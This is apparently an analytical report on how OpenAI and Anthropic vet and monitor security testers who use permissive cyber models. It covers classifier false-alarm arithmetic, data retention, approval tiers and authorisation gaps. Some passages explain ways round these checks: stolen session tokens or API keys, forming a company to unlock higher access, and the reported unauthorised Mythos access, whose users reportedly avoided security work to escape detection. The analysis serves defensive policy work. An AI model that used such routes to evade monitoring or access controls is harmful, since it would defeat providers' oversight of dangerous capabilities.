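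Owners would also have to publish and sign these files. Large companies with bounty programmes might do so readily, but a small business that hires a tester once a year may not know how. If an AI company required a signed file for every live test, it would turn away testers whose clients had given valid permission on paper. The company could start by accepting signed files as a faster alternative to manual review, and require them only for the riskiest actions.

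### Code analysed offline

None of this helps much when a user asks a model to study code without touching a live system. The tool checks the permission before it sends a command to an address, and this work involves no address. The model reads and writes files, and one of the files it writes may be a working exploit.

A provider could refuse to write exploits unless the software's owner had given signed permission. For the payment page, the maintainer would have to sign. This would stop the thief if he could not disguise the code, but it would also stop anyone else from testing software they are legally free to install and attack on their own computers. For some software it is not obvious who would sign, such as the Linux kernel, which contains code from thousands of people and companies.

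The hired tester can do the same offline work in May, before his permission starts, and nobody would object. The exploit becomes a problem only if he uses it on a system whose owner has not agreed, and he can do that from another computer without using the AI model again.

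## Conduct over time: what monitoring can show

When a user builds an exploit with an AI model and runs it from another computer, the provider may never learn what the user did with it. But many attackers keep using the model after they have broken in, and their requests at that stage give the provider evidence that a passport or letter of authorisation can't.

Suppose the hired tester and the thief each spend a week on the payment page with the same model:

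| Day | The hired tester | The thief |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | Finds flaws in the code | Finds flaws in the code |
| Tuesday | Writes exploits for them | Writes exploits for them |
| Wednesday | Runs an exploit against one shop | Runs an exploit against forty shops |
| Thursday | Retrieves one test order as proof | Downloads every customer's card number |
| Friday | Writes a report for the shop | Sorts the card numbers by bank |

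On Monday and Tuesday the provider cannot tell the thief from the tester. On Wednesday it has some reason to doubt the thief, though a large security firm could have forty clients. By Thursday the thief has taken far more data than a test needs, and on Friday he does something that no shop would pay a tester to do. A provider that judged each message separately could still miss Friday's request, because sorting a list of numbers is an ordinary task.

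By then it is too late to protect the forty shops from the theft, but the provider can still warn them and cut off the thief's access before he attacks other shops.

Other patterns emerge only when a provider looks at many messages together. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) mentions users who repeatedly probe the safeguards, coordinate several accounts, or disguise threats as routine research. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of someone who sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt, hoping one will work.

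A named victim is especially useful. If the thief mentions a shop, the provider can ask whether the shop ordered a test, as long as the provider reaches one of the few people there who would know.

Monitoring can also link accounts to each other. Two accounts that handle the same stolen files probably belong to the same person or group. A sudden change in how an account is used can mean that someone has stolen it, for example if the account of a bank's accounting team starts scanning other companies' networks. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that the company has seen attackers misuse credentials stolen from business customers, and that this is difficult to detect without monitoring traffic.

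### From a flag to a ban

People cannot read millions of conversations, so monitoring starts with classifiers like those that block prohibited requests. When the work is dual-use, a flag may only be a reason for a person to review the conversation.

By default, Anthropic's staff cannot read the conversations it retains from business customers under these rules. When a classifier flags a conversation, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and each access is recorded in a log they cannot alter. Anthropic deletes the conversations after 30 days unless a classifier has flagged them or the law requires keeping them.

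If the reviewers find a violation, Anthropic can ban the account or, for members of its Cyber Verification Program, narrow their access. For instance, it could block a firm from writing exploits but still allow malware analysis. Investigators may also follow the evidence from one account to others, as they did during the ten days they spent banning the accounts of the espionage group GTG-1002.

### A study of 832 banned accounts

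*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic's automated systems and investigators had found these and other accounts, and the researchers included only those they knew enough about to list the user's methods.

They summarised what each user had done and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, which produced 13,873 actions covering 482 techniques. They also scored each user's risk from 0 to 100 by adding three ratings: how threatening the user seemed, how much the model had contributed, and how much damage the user had done or could do. They added the ratings because multiplying them would give a score of zero to someone who had built working malware but had no known victim yet.

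The share of the users who scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. The researchers acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. Newer models could also have let similar attackers attempt more.

Most users wanted help preparing an attack, and 560 of the 832 used Claude to develop malware. Only 54 used it for lateral movement, or going from one machine to another inside a victim's network. Those 54 had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group, and no other technique was as strong a marker of high risk. Some other hands-on work, such as extracting stored passwords from a machine, was three to five times as common among the highest-risk users as in the whole group.

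Users' technical skill was a weak guide to their risk. Its correlation with the rest of their risk score was 0.28, so skill accounted for only about 8% of the variation in the rest of the score. The number of techniques a user tried was a similarly weak guide, with a correlation of 0.27. GTG-1002 got the maximum score of 100 with 30 techniques, while several low-risk users tried more.

The study compares a difference in averages with two correlations, so it does not establish exactly how much better a marker of risk hands-on work is. The result may also be partly circular, because someone already moving through a victim's network can do more damage, and damage is part of the risk score. The researchers removed skill from the score before testing how skill correlated with it, and a similar correction for hands-on work would make the comparison fairer.

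A more serious limitation is that the study includes only accounts that Anthropic caught. Attackers who escaped notice may behave differently. If Anthropic banned some honest testers by mistake, the study counts them as attackers.

The study also has no comparison group of honest users. Of the banned accounts, 54 (6.5%) used the model for lateral movement, which means moving through a network from one machine to another. Honest penetration testers do this too, because clients often pay them to find out how far an intruder could get. If 20% of approved testers used the model for lateral movement, which is plausible, it would be about three times as common among them as among attackers. Observing it would then lower the probability that a user is an attacker, even though it distinguishes the most dangerous attackers from the rest.

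The study is therefore more useful for deciding which confirmed attackers to investigate first than for telling an attacker from a tester. Anthropic has also used it for detection. Guru and colleagues report that the company is expanding its classifiers to catch the techniques associated with high scores, and is developing ways to detect attacks in which an AI agent carries out many steps by itself. Red teams increasingly have reason to use agents in the same way, so these methods will probably flag some of them too.

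### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms if attackers are rare. Suppose that 1,000 of a million sessions are malicious, and that the classifier flags 95% of malicious sessions and 1% of honest ones. These figures are invented, like the others in the table:

| | All users | Vetted users | Vetted users who set off more false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
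| Malicious sessions | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Malicious sessions flagged | 950 | 95 | 95 |
| Malicious sessions missed | 50 | 5 | 5 |
| Honest sessions flagged | 9,990 | 9,999 | 49,995 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 8.7% | 0.9% | 0.2% |

Among all users, 950 of the 10,940 alarms are correct, or about 8.7%. If the provider admits only people who pass its identity and professional checks, and this removes nine-tenths of the malicious sessions, the classifier is as accurate as before, but only 95 of its 10,094 alarms are correct, or about 0.9%.

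This happens because vetting removes attackers without making the classifier any less likely to flag honest people. Vetting is still worthwhile, because it cuts the number of unnoticed malicious sessions from 50 to 5. But a provider can no longer treat an alarm as a good reason to suspend someone, since more than 99 of every 100 alarms concern honest work.

The last column is probably the most realistic for penetration testers, because their normal work is the kind of behaviour the classifier is meant to detect. If it flags 5% of their honest sessions, only about 1 alarm in 500 is correct.

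A provider could raise the threshold for an alarm, but would then miss more attackers. Human review works better if the reviewers can see evidence that the classifier did not use. Suppose they confirm 90% of the correct alarms and wrongly confirm 2% of the false ones. Among all users, about 81% of the confirmed cases would be malicious. Among the vetted users in the middle column, only 30% would be, so banning every user with a confirmed alarm would exclude more honest testers than attackers.

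Rereading a flagged message tells a reviewer little, because an exploit looks as alarming to a reviewer as it does to a classifier. Repeated alarms of one kind don't prove much either, since a tester who sets off the classifier by writing exploits one day will probably set it off the next day for the same innocent reason. A reviewer learns more from a different kind of evidence, such as whether the client confirms the test, or whether the user went on to write a test report or a ransom note.

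A provider should normally ask a vetted tester for an explanation before banning them. While it waits for the rules of engagement, it could pause the tester's attacks on live systems and allow lower-risk work to continue. It would have much less reason to wait if the session already contained a ransom demand.

At ten minutes for each alarm, reviewing the 10,094 alarms from vetted users would take one person about 42 full working weeks and turn up at most 95 malicious sessions. Johnson reports that OpenAI has added more monitoring for GPT-6 Cyber and that the model checks in more often when a user asks for high-risk work. That gives the company more chances to catch misuse, but also more alarms to review.

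### Monitoring and clients' secrets

Providers need to keep conversations for a while to compare them. When a shop hires a penetration tester, his conversations may contain its passwords, its customers' records and security flaws it has not yet fixed. The tester has usually promised to keep all of this confidential, and the shop may not know that he is using an AI model.

Many businesses prefer zero data retention, meaning that the provider does not keep their requests and answers. In June 2026, Anthropic stopped offering this as standard for its most capable models and began keeping their conversations for 30 days. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes a risk report in which Anthropic predicted that the decision would be unpopular and could hurt its business. The company still called retention "essential to detect and prevent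 sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests".

Everyone in the Cyber Verification Program must also accept data retention, unless their organisation has an exemption. The exemption covers only internal use, so it excludes a firm's work for clients, whose secrets the firm has promised to protect.

By default, OpenAI keeps logs of business customers' requests through its programming interface for up to 30 days, but approved customers can choose zero data retention. Admission to its Daybreak programme does not include this option. To use GPT-6 Cyber in a project with zero data retention, customers must set up a substitute called Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns without showing the conversations to OpenAI's staff.

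Even short retention creates a risk for the tester's client. The client may take more than 30 days to repair a flaw, so the provider could hold a description of it while a thief could still use it. Keeping such descriptions for thousands of testers also makes the provider a more attractive target. Encryption and strict limits on access reduce this danger, but the tester has to rely on the provider to apply them properly.

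### The dispute over Daybreak data

Retaining a conversation to look for misuse is different from using it to train a model. OpenAI blurred the distinction in late October 2026, when it told users of Daybreak Blue, the lower of Daybreak's two levels, about a change by email. From 29 November, it would use sessions on personal accounts "to improve our models, including to help strengthen safeguards against cyber misuse". This would apply even to users who had turned off the setting that lets OpenAI train on their conversations.

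These users had not had to think about that setting before. Daybreak requires them to turn on extra account security, which automatically switches training off (KIberblick, *OpenAI trainiert mit Daybreak-Blue-Sitzungen*, 2026). The change did not apply to business and enterprise accounts.

Security researchers objected that their sessions often contain clients' unpublished vulnerabilities, which they have no right to put into a training set. Some also feared that OpenAI would use their work to train models that compete with them.

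OpenAI then sent a second email promising a separate way to opt out of training, according to KIberblick. The company could still use sessions that a safety check had flagged, but only for safety purposes. Fouad Matin, a safety lead at OpenAI, told Johnson that the company would use the data to prevent abuse, not to train on defenders' work. He said the original message was meant to make clear that OpenAI could use this data for safety.

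That purpose is narrower than the one the first email described, so the researchers had good reason to object. The clarification still leaves them with some uncertainty, because "safety purposes" could include training a classifier on a tester's flagged sessions. By the arithmetic above, most flagged sessions from vetted users would probably be honest work.

KIberblick advises testers to move client work to a business account and to agree with their clients which accounts and tools may handle the data. This is good advice for a firm, but it may be less practical for an independent researcher who has only a personal account. She also cannot use Private Safety Processing on that account, because it does not cover consumer ChatGPT plans, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

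### Logs that the customer keeps

Both companies are trying to monitor conversations while keeping them confidential, by leaving them in storage that the customer controls. Anthropic's version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, lets customers keep conversations in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of this data for signs of serious misuse or stolen credentials. Anthropic designed Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with more than 100 customers, including large banks that have to control who sees certain information. The company had planned to release it broadly in autumn 2026, but it was not yet generally available in early December.

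Anthropic's *Covered Models* says that, until then, eligible customers can use the Fable models without retention for their own internal business applications. Anthropic still applies its real-time classifiers to these customers and can withdraw the arrangement if they misuse it.

OpenAI's Private Safety Processing works in a similar way but gives OpenAI more information when something looks wrong:

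| Arrangement | Who stores the conversations | Who learns of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 30-day retention | Anthropic or the customer's cloud company | Anthropic, whose approved reviewers can read the conversation |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer, if it chooses to | The customer, whose own staff can review it |
| Zero data retention with Private Safety Processing | The customer | The customer gets the full alert, and OpenAI gets its type and severity |

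If OpenAI needs to investigate or prevent severe misuse, it can withdraw a customer's zero data retention for particular models after notifying the customer in writing. It can then keep the conversations that its classifiers flag and have people read them.

Sending alarms to the customer works well if the problem is a stolen password or a dishonest employee. A bank's security team, for example, knows what its staff should be doing and can ask them about an alarm. However, Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer has to find people to deal with the alerts.

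Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works badly if the customer is the attacker. Suppose that Bastion Secure, the sham company that FIN7 set up to recruit hackers, had qualified for it. Anthropic's classifiers might still have blocked Bastion's worst requests, but the alarms about its other work would have gone to Bastion. Anthropic would therefore have to be much more careful about which companies it allowed to use the system.

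OpenAI would at least learn that Bastion had set off an alarm, and could suspend Bastion. But an honest red team might set off an alarm of the same type and severity. If OpenAI suspended that team by mistake, the team could appeal by sharing information about its work, but this might include the client secrets it had chosen zero data retention to protect.

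## How OpenAI and Anthropic decide whom to admit

The less a provider can see of its customers' conversations, the more it has to rely on choosing whom to admit. In 2026, OpenAI started by letting large numbers of individuals verify their identity, then reserved its most permissive models for a smaller group. Anthropic instead started that year by giving its most capable model to companies it had chosen, and six months later let other professionals apply for models of that class.

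### OpenAI: from identity checks to Daybreak

OpenAI launched its first scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, on 5 February 2026. *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (Willison, 2026) reports that individuals who wanted fewer refusals sent a photo of a government identity document, which Persona processed. Researchers and teams who wanted a more permissive model could only express interest in an invitation-only programme.

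In April OpenAI said it was expanding the scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its general model trained to refuse less security work. Companies applied through an OpenAI account representative, according to SecureWorld's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.4-Cyber, Expands Trusted Access Program* (2026). OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) lists Bank of America, JPMorgan Chase, Cisco and Nvidia among the early members.

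OpenAI wrote in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It therefore wanted clear, objective criteria, such as identity checks, and planned to automate more of the decisions over time.

OpenAI has followed this principle fairly closely for individuals, but much less closely for its most permissive models. In June it offered an updated GPT-5.5-Cyber only to vetted security companies and researchers, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). On 10 August it introduced the current levels, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, along with GPT-5.6-Cyber for Red customers. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had been complaining about refusals by then. In November OpenAI released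 GPT-6 Cyber to only a limited number of Red customers, according to Johnson.

Red has become more permissive as well as more selective. In OpenAI's August test, GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3% of the advanced requests and its successor completed 95.0%. Because the newer model blocks so few of these requests, admitting the wrong customer is a more serious mistake.

### Anthropic: from chosen companies to applications

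Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. The project gave selected companies, including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had not released to the public, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*. Anthropic wanted to give the organisations that secure the world's most critical software time to repair flaws before malicious actors got a model with similar abilities, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026).

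Anthropic made verification much easier by choosing the members itself. Finding out who speaks for Apple is simpler than vetting a stranger with a new company. And when Apple looks for flaws in its own software, it needs nobody else's permission. But a scheme like this excludes good researchers whom Anthropic has never heard of. It also doesn't protect against dishonest employees at member companies, the kind of insider Peter Williams was at Trenchant.

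Other professionals could apply to the first Cyber Verification Program, which had a single level. Anthropic's *Real time cyber safeguards on Claude* describes it as a free scheme for the Opus and Sonnet models. In an email on 2 September, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), Anthropic told one successful applicant that it had adjusted its safeguards to allow the work the applicant had described, and would no longer block "basic pentesting, red teaming, and bug bounty use cases" by default on that account.

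On 6 October Anthropic replaced the single level with three: Defense Access, Red Team Access and Specialized Access. It also added Mythos models to the programme. Penetration testing and red teaming now fall under the middle level, Red Team Access, which is not open to individuals.

Anthropic also offers some of Mythos's capabilities without letting people use the model directly. Since August, Enterprise customers have been able to have Mythos 5 scan their code. They get a list of flaws with suggested repairs, but they cannot ask the model for an exploit. Anthropic reasons that malicious users can do the most harm when they can steer the model themselves. This is a sensible precaution, though a thief with an Enterprise account could still submit the payment page's code and learn where its flaws are. He would then need another way to write the exploits.

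### What each level allows

These were the levels in early December 2026:

| Level | Who may apply | What it unlocks | Who reviews, and how fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue (OpenAI) | Adults and organisations | Fewer refusals on some general models, for work such as code review, malware analysis and checking repairs | OpenAI, with identity checks by Persona. No target given |
| Daybreak Red (OpenAI) | Organisations | Fewer refusals on the newest general models, plus GPT-5.6-Cyber, for penetration testing and vulnerability research | OpenAI, with business checks by Persona. No target given |
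| GPT-6 Cyber (OpenAI) | Organisations that already have Red | OpenAI's newest security model | OpenAI, separately. No target given |
| Defense Access (Anthropic) | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, and confirming and ranking flaws | Anthropic, in about two days |
| Red Team Access (Anthropic) | Organisations | Penetration testing, red teaming and writing exploits, for up to 75 people | Anthropic, in about two weeks, though high demand is causing delays |
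| Specialized Access (Anthropic) | Organisations | Attacks on critical infrastructure with permission, and research into the most dangerous techniques, for up to 25 people | Anthropic and the US government. No target |

OpenAI reduces refusals for Blue users on the older GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Some individuals have Red access as an exception, but others cannot apply for it.

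One of OpenAI's demonstrations shows what a customer gains by moving from Blue to Red. The user asked for a Mac program that would get past the prompts protecting stored passwords and decrypt the Chrome browser's cookies, the small files that keep people logged in to websites. A thief could use this program to get into someone's accounts, but a red team could also use it to show a client that its accounts are vulnerable. GPT-5.6 Sol refused to write the program for a Blue user, whereas GPT-5.6-Cyber went ahead for a Red user. The request did not mention a client, a target or a purpose, so the user's approved status was the only sign that the program would be used legitimately.

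Both companies forbid some things at every level. Anthropic forbids the mass destruction of data or devices, taking services offline, physical damage, extortion, election interference and anything with stated malicious intent. Some of these rules apply even if the system's owner agrees. For example, a shop might reasonably pay a tester to find out how much traffic its website can handle before it fails, but Anthropic's approval would not cover an attack that took the site offline.

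OpenAI's rule depends more on permission. Its Cyber Abuse Policy forbids compromising a system's security, and it counts dual-use work as abuse if the user acts maliciously, without authorisation or beyond what was authorised. That would cover the hired tester who tries one last exploit on 20 June and the one who follows a flaw into the card company's server. But to enforce the rule in these cases, OpenAI would have to know what the shop had agreed to.

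### How the companies review applications

Individuals applying for Blue must be at least 18, pay for an eligible plan, secure their account with a physical key and pass an identity check. Daybreak is unavailable in some regions.

An administrator has to submit an organisation's application, and Persona may then ask for proof that the business is genuine. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* says that OpenAI carries out its own "eligibility and suitability checks" afterwards. An organisation that wants Red has to ask its account representative.

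OpenAI considers the applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider security community, and has published these factors since at least June. The last factor is hard to reconcile with the clear, objective criteria it wanted in April, because a well-known testing firm could be admitted while a lesser-known one with equally good documents is refused. However, a reviewer who uses judgement may notice something odd about a front company whose documents are in order.

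Anthropic publishes much more detailed requirements for its higher levels, including the professional evidence described earlier. It reviews applications itself, according to *ArmorCode gets verified Claude access for cyber defence* (Lagonsin, 2026). An organisation that applies for a higher level can use a lower one it qualifies for while it waits. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days, and Anthropic suggests doing so if they have stronger evidence.

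Publishing the list helps honest firms and impostors equally to see which document is missing. OpenAI discloses less. If an individual fails verification and remains ineligible, OpenAI's support staff cannot overrule the decision or explain the checks behind it. This makes it harder for an impostor to learn from a failed attempt, but it also gives an honest person little idea of what to correct.

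Mistakes are difficult to undo. OpenAI admits that its verification process had a technical fault. After fixing it, the company removed access from the affected Blue accounts and invited their owners to reapply. One user described the result on OpenAI's forum, in *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue*. They had used Blue for more than a month, lost access because of the fault and applied again. This time, OpenAI told them that either it could not verify their identity or their account was ineligible. Support could not restore the earlier result. This is only the user's account, but a message that gives two possible reasons doesn't tell an applicant whether submitting better identification would help.

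Customers cannot avoid these reviews by getting the models through a cloud company. People who use Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft still have to apply to Anthropic, and people who use Daybreak through Amazon still need OpenAI's approval. OpenAI also says that no contract or purchase guarantees access.

### What the companies check and what they take on trust

The table below sorts the main requirements by how much evidence the provider gets. "Checked" means the provider, or a company working for it, compares the applicant's claim with evidence. "Attested" means the applicant states a fact about itself. "Trust" means the applicant only agrees to a rule about what it will do later.

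| Requirement | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| The individual is who they claim to be | Checked | Checked |
| The organisation exists | Checked | Checked |
| The applicant has a professional record | Part of OpenAI's own review, with no detailed list of accepted evidence | Checked for Red Team Access |
| The applicant does the security work it describes | Attested, then reviewed | Attested, then reviewed |
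| Accounts are secure | Checked for individuals' physical keys, partly checked for organisations | Mostly attested, though software checks some settings |
| Staff have passed background checks | Not listed | Attested for Red Team and Specialized Access |
| The applicant may test critical systems such as power grids | Not listed separately | Checked for Specialized Access, by type of system |
| The owner has agreed to each test | Trust | Attested by in-house and government red teams, trust for testing firms |
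| The tester stays within the agreed scope | Trust | Trust |
| The tester uses exploits only where the owner allows it | Trust | Trust |

The companies have good evidence about who an applicant is, some evidence about what they usually do, and almost none about any particular test. Monitoring may reveal that a user has broken one of the rules in the last three rows, but usually only after an attack has begun.

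OpenAI's list of controls for Daybreak also includes "legal attestations". If these cover permission for each test, OpenAI's entry in that row should be "attested". Such attestations would make it easier to hold a dishonest applicant responsible, but OpenAI still would not know whether a particular shop had agreed to a test.

### Permission for a particular test

To know that the test of the payment page was authorised, a provider would have to know that the shop had agreed to let these two testers carry it out from 1 to 12 June. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic describes a step for finding this out.

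Anthropic requires in-house red teams to confirm advance approval for each test, and asks the same of government teams. Its list of evidence for testing firms has no such item, which is odd because a firm that attacks a different client's systems every week has more ways to get permission wrong than a team that attacks its own employer's. The firm may still use Red Team Access only for authorised work. But if it submits a redacted contract with its application, the contract shows at most that a client once agreed to a test.

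Specialized Access comes closer to checking authorisation, because applicants must show that they are allowed to test the kind of system they name, such as flight systems or the networks banks use to send each other money. But someone allowed to test power grids in general may not have a particular operator's permission to test its grid on a given day.

OpenAI forbids customers from testing systems unless they own them or have explicit permission. It also promises "scope controls" on the programme's main page, *Daybreak*. In its practical advice, it tells customers to specify which systems and actions are authorised and to enforce those limits with permission settings in its coding tool, which apply whatever limits the customer enters.

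Each request that a tester's software sends to GPT-6 Cyber includes the model's name, the Daybreak level and a key that identifies the customer's project. OpenAI can tell from these details that the customer is approved to use the model, but not who owns the target.

In May, OpenAI named the three things it needed to know with more confidence. Most of the requirements it has added since then, such as physical keys for individuals and single sign-on for Red customers, concern who the user is.

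The work of checking every test would probably be manageable. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 approved firms each carry out 40 tests a year, and that a reviewer needs 20 minutes to find the client's number and confirm each test. That would take about 13,300 hours a year, the work of roughly eight full-time staff.

Speed and secrecy would be harder problems. The shop's test lasts 12 days, so a two-week check would finish after the test ended. A client that has hidden a red-team exercise from most of its staff may be reluctant to discuss it with an AI company. A provider could reduce both problems by checking only attacks on live systems and accepting the kind of signed permission described earlier.

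### An independent bounty hunter

Suppose that the researcher who found other customers' orders on the shop's website had applied to both programmes before she began.

At OpenAI, an applicant could get Blue access if the identity check worked. In *Issue with ID/Passport Verification for TAC*, Alenezi, a self-described certified bounty hunter, reports that the check kept failing and restarting. Another user replied that it had worked on an iPhone after causing trouble on Windows and Android. With Blue access, the applicant would get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol, but might still have trouble with advanced exploit work, which the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol nearly always refused even for Blue users.

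At Anthropic she could get Defense Access, probably within a couple of days. She would need photo ID and a description of her work, but no certificate or record of past bounties. Anthropic treats independent bounty research as internal use if she follows the bounty programme's rules, so she would not need the further approval required for client work.

Defense Access would let her confirm flaws but not write exploits, an awkward limit for a bounty hunter. She could ask Claude to confirm that changing a number in the web address reveals somebody else's order, because that is validating a flaw. Asking it to combine that flaw with another to take over the server would probably count as developing an exploit, even though the shop might pay her more for the exploit.

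She could try to get around the limit by forming a company. A recent CVE credit in the company's name would count as professional evidence for Red Team Access, so the company would not have to wait until it had been registered for a year. It would need an eligible business account, and she would have to attest to background checks on its staff, even if she were the only employee. Anthropic might still refuse, but its written rules allow this route, so the difference between an individual and an organisation may sometimes be mostly a matter of registration.

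When she next asks for help retrieving an order, both companies will know her legal name and how she describes her work. They won't know from her approval which website she is testing, whether it has a bounty programme or how many orders its rules let her open. If she downloads ten thousand orders, they will be able to identify the account holder.

### A two-year-old testing firm

Suppose the firm the shop hired is two years old and has three testers. Two of them have certificates in offensive security, but the firm has no accreditation and has not been credited in any CVE record.

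The firm could apply to Anthropic as a smaller testing firm, submitting the combination of weaker evidence described earlier, including a redacted contract from the past year. It could use Defense Access while it waited, and would get Red Team Access if Anthropic found the evidence convincing.

The firm still couldn't use that access on the shop's payment page until Anthropic separately approved it for client work. Anthropic aims to review those applications in about a week. If the firm applied for the two approvals one after the other and Anthropic met both targets, the process would take about three weeks. A firm that first applied on the day the shop signed the contract might well not be approved in time for the test.

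The firm would find it harder to get access from OpenAI. Ordinary Daybreak approval excludes security services for third parties, so the firm would have to join a separate scheme that OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes. Its members include Accenture, IBM, NCC Group and SpecterOps. Smaller firms can ask to join, but three testers with a two-year-old business might not be the kind of partner OpenAI wants.

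If the firm were admitted as a partner, it would agree the limits of each job with its client. OpenAI says that safeguards for this work can include defined testing scopes, logging and human oversight. These safeguards bring OpenAI closer to checking individual tests than its ordinary Daybreak approval does, but OpenAI does not say that it confirms the limits with the client.

On 5 June one of the firm's testers asks for an exploit for the shop's payment page. Anthropic would know that the firm exists, that two of its testers passed an exam, how it delivers its service and that it apparently finished a job for somebody in the past year. The firm's approval would still be valid on 20 June, eight days after the shop's permission ended. The firm would also have the same approval if the tester meant to attack a shop that had never hired it.

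### A power company's red team

Of the three applicants, a power company's red team could probably give the providers the most evidence, but it could also do the most damage if they misjudged it.

Anthropic says that Defense Access suits most companies that run critical infrastructure, and that running such infrastructure does not in itself qualify a company for any higher level of access. To get Red Team Access, the company would have to prove that it has a security programme, for instance with a current security certificate or the relevant part of its annual report. It would also have to name the red team and its leader, show some evidence of the team's skill, provide the company's listing in the industry's official register, and confirm that each test has advance approval.

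That would be enough for attacks on the company's office network. To attack the systems that control the grid, the team would probably need Specialized Access. It would have to explain what it could not do with Red Team Access, then wait while Anthropic reviewed the application with the US government. The government may be able to confirm facts that Anthropic could not easily check alone, such as whether the company runs the equipment it names. In the meantime, the team could use Red Team Access if it qualified. It would not be allowed to cause physical damage at any level of access.

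The company would ask its OpenAI account representative about Red and could seek separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber. It might also pay less than other customers, because OpenAI has set aside $1 billion to subsidise Daybreak over six months for groups including infrastructure operators, local governments and community banks.

Either provider would then have good reason to believe that the team worked for a real power company. If the team tested only its employer's systems, permission would be much simpler than it is for the testing firm, because the tester and the system owner would belong to the same organisation.

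But it would not always be clear who could approve a test. Suppose the team asks a model to attack a substation controller that the company shares with the regional grid operator. The power company's head of security has approved the test and believes that is enough. The grid operator, like the sheriff in Iowa, thinks nobody can approve it without asking him. The provider would have checked the company's registration, its security programme and the team's skills, but would still be relying on the head of security to know whose controller it was.

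## Approved status: how it is checked, stolen and passed on

After a provider approves the power company's red team, it has to recognise the team's requests. It records the approval in its own system, attached to an account, and can look it up without asking the user. It cannot rely on a message such as "I am an approved tester", because anyone can type that.

A thief can copy the Daybreak Red setting that approved customers' software sends with each request. But OpenAI also requires a key from a project where Red is switched on, and only an approved organisation can switch it on. No prompt to the model can change that, so the thief needs an approved organisation's key.

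### What the record covers

Anthropic approves each of an organisation's accounts separately, so a company that uses both Claude and Claude Console, the version for software developers, has to apply for each. An administrator then chooses who gets access, by role on Enterprise plans and by workspace (a separate area with its own members and settings) in the Console. On Team plans, approval covers every user, whatever their job.

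OpenAI's approval is off by default. An owner turns it on for particular people or projects, and users of the coding tool Codex must also turn it on before making a request. A tester who only wants help with her invoicing program therefore gets the ordinary safeguards unless she has left the approval on, but a thief who takes over her account can also turn it on.

The record identifies an account but doesn't show who is using it. When the tester signs in, her browser receives a session token, a string of characters that it sends with each later request so that she doesn't have to sign in again. Programs often use an API key, a similar string that can stay valid much longer. A provider normally accepts either string from whoever sends it, so a thief with a copy gets the same access as the tester.

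A provider can lose track of who is using an account even if nobody has stolen anything. When an in-house team applies for Red Team Access, Anthropic asks for its approximate headcount, but the published requirements don't include a list of members. Customers may add only people who belong to that team, and Anthropic relies on the customers' administrators to follow this rule.

### The Mythos incident

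A small group reportedly got into Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced that only selected companies could use it. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) based this account on one unnamed person and on documents its reporters had seen.

SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that the group met in a private online forum and that one member worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. The group found the model by combining that member's credentials with information from a data breach at Mercor, an AI recruiting and training company. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026), the group guessed the model's web address from the pattern Anthropic used for other models.

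Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It said it had no indication that the activity had gone beyond the vendor or affected Anthropic's own systems.

The group showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, which is good evidence that it could use Mythos. The other details depend much more on the unnamed source, who said the group had used the model regularly but not for cybersecurity work, reportedly to avoid detection. The source also claimed the group had access to other unreleased Anthropic models.

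In late April, VKTR reported that Anthropic had not confirmed how the group got in, whether it still had access, or whether it had used the model's hacking abilities. Anthropic does not appear to have published any findings about the incident since. In September, Anthropic said it had found no malicious hacking on Mythos models among the operations it had disrupted since December 2025. That fits the source's account of what the group avoided but doesn't explain how the group got in.

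Public accounts also leave it unclear whether the contractor's employee had permission to use Mythos. If the employee did, the weakness was that other people could use the same credentials. If not, somebody failed to check whether the account was approved for that model, a check that should refuse unapproved users even if they guess the right address.

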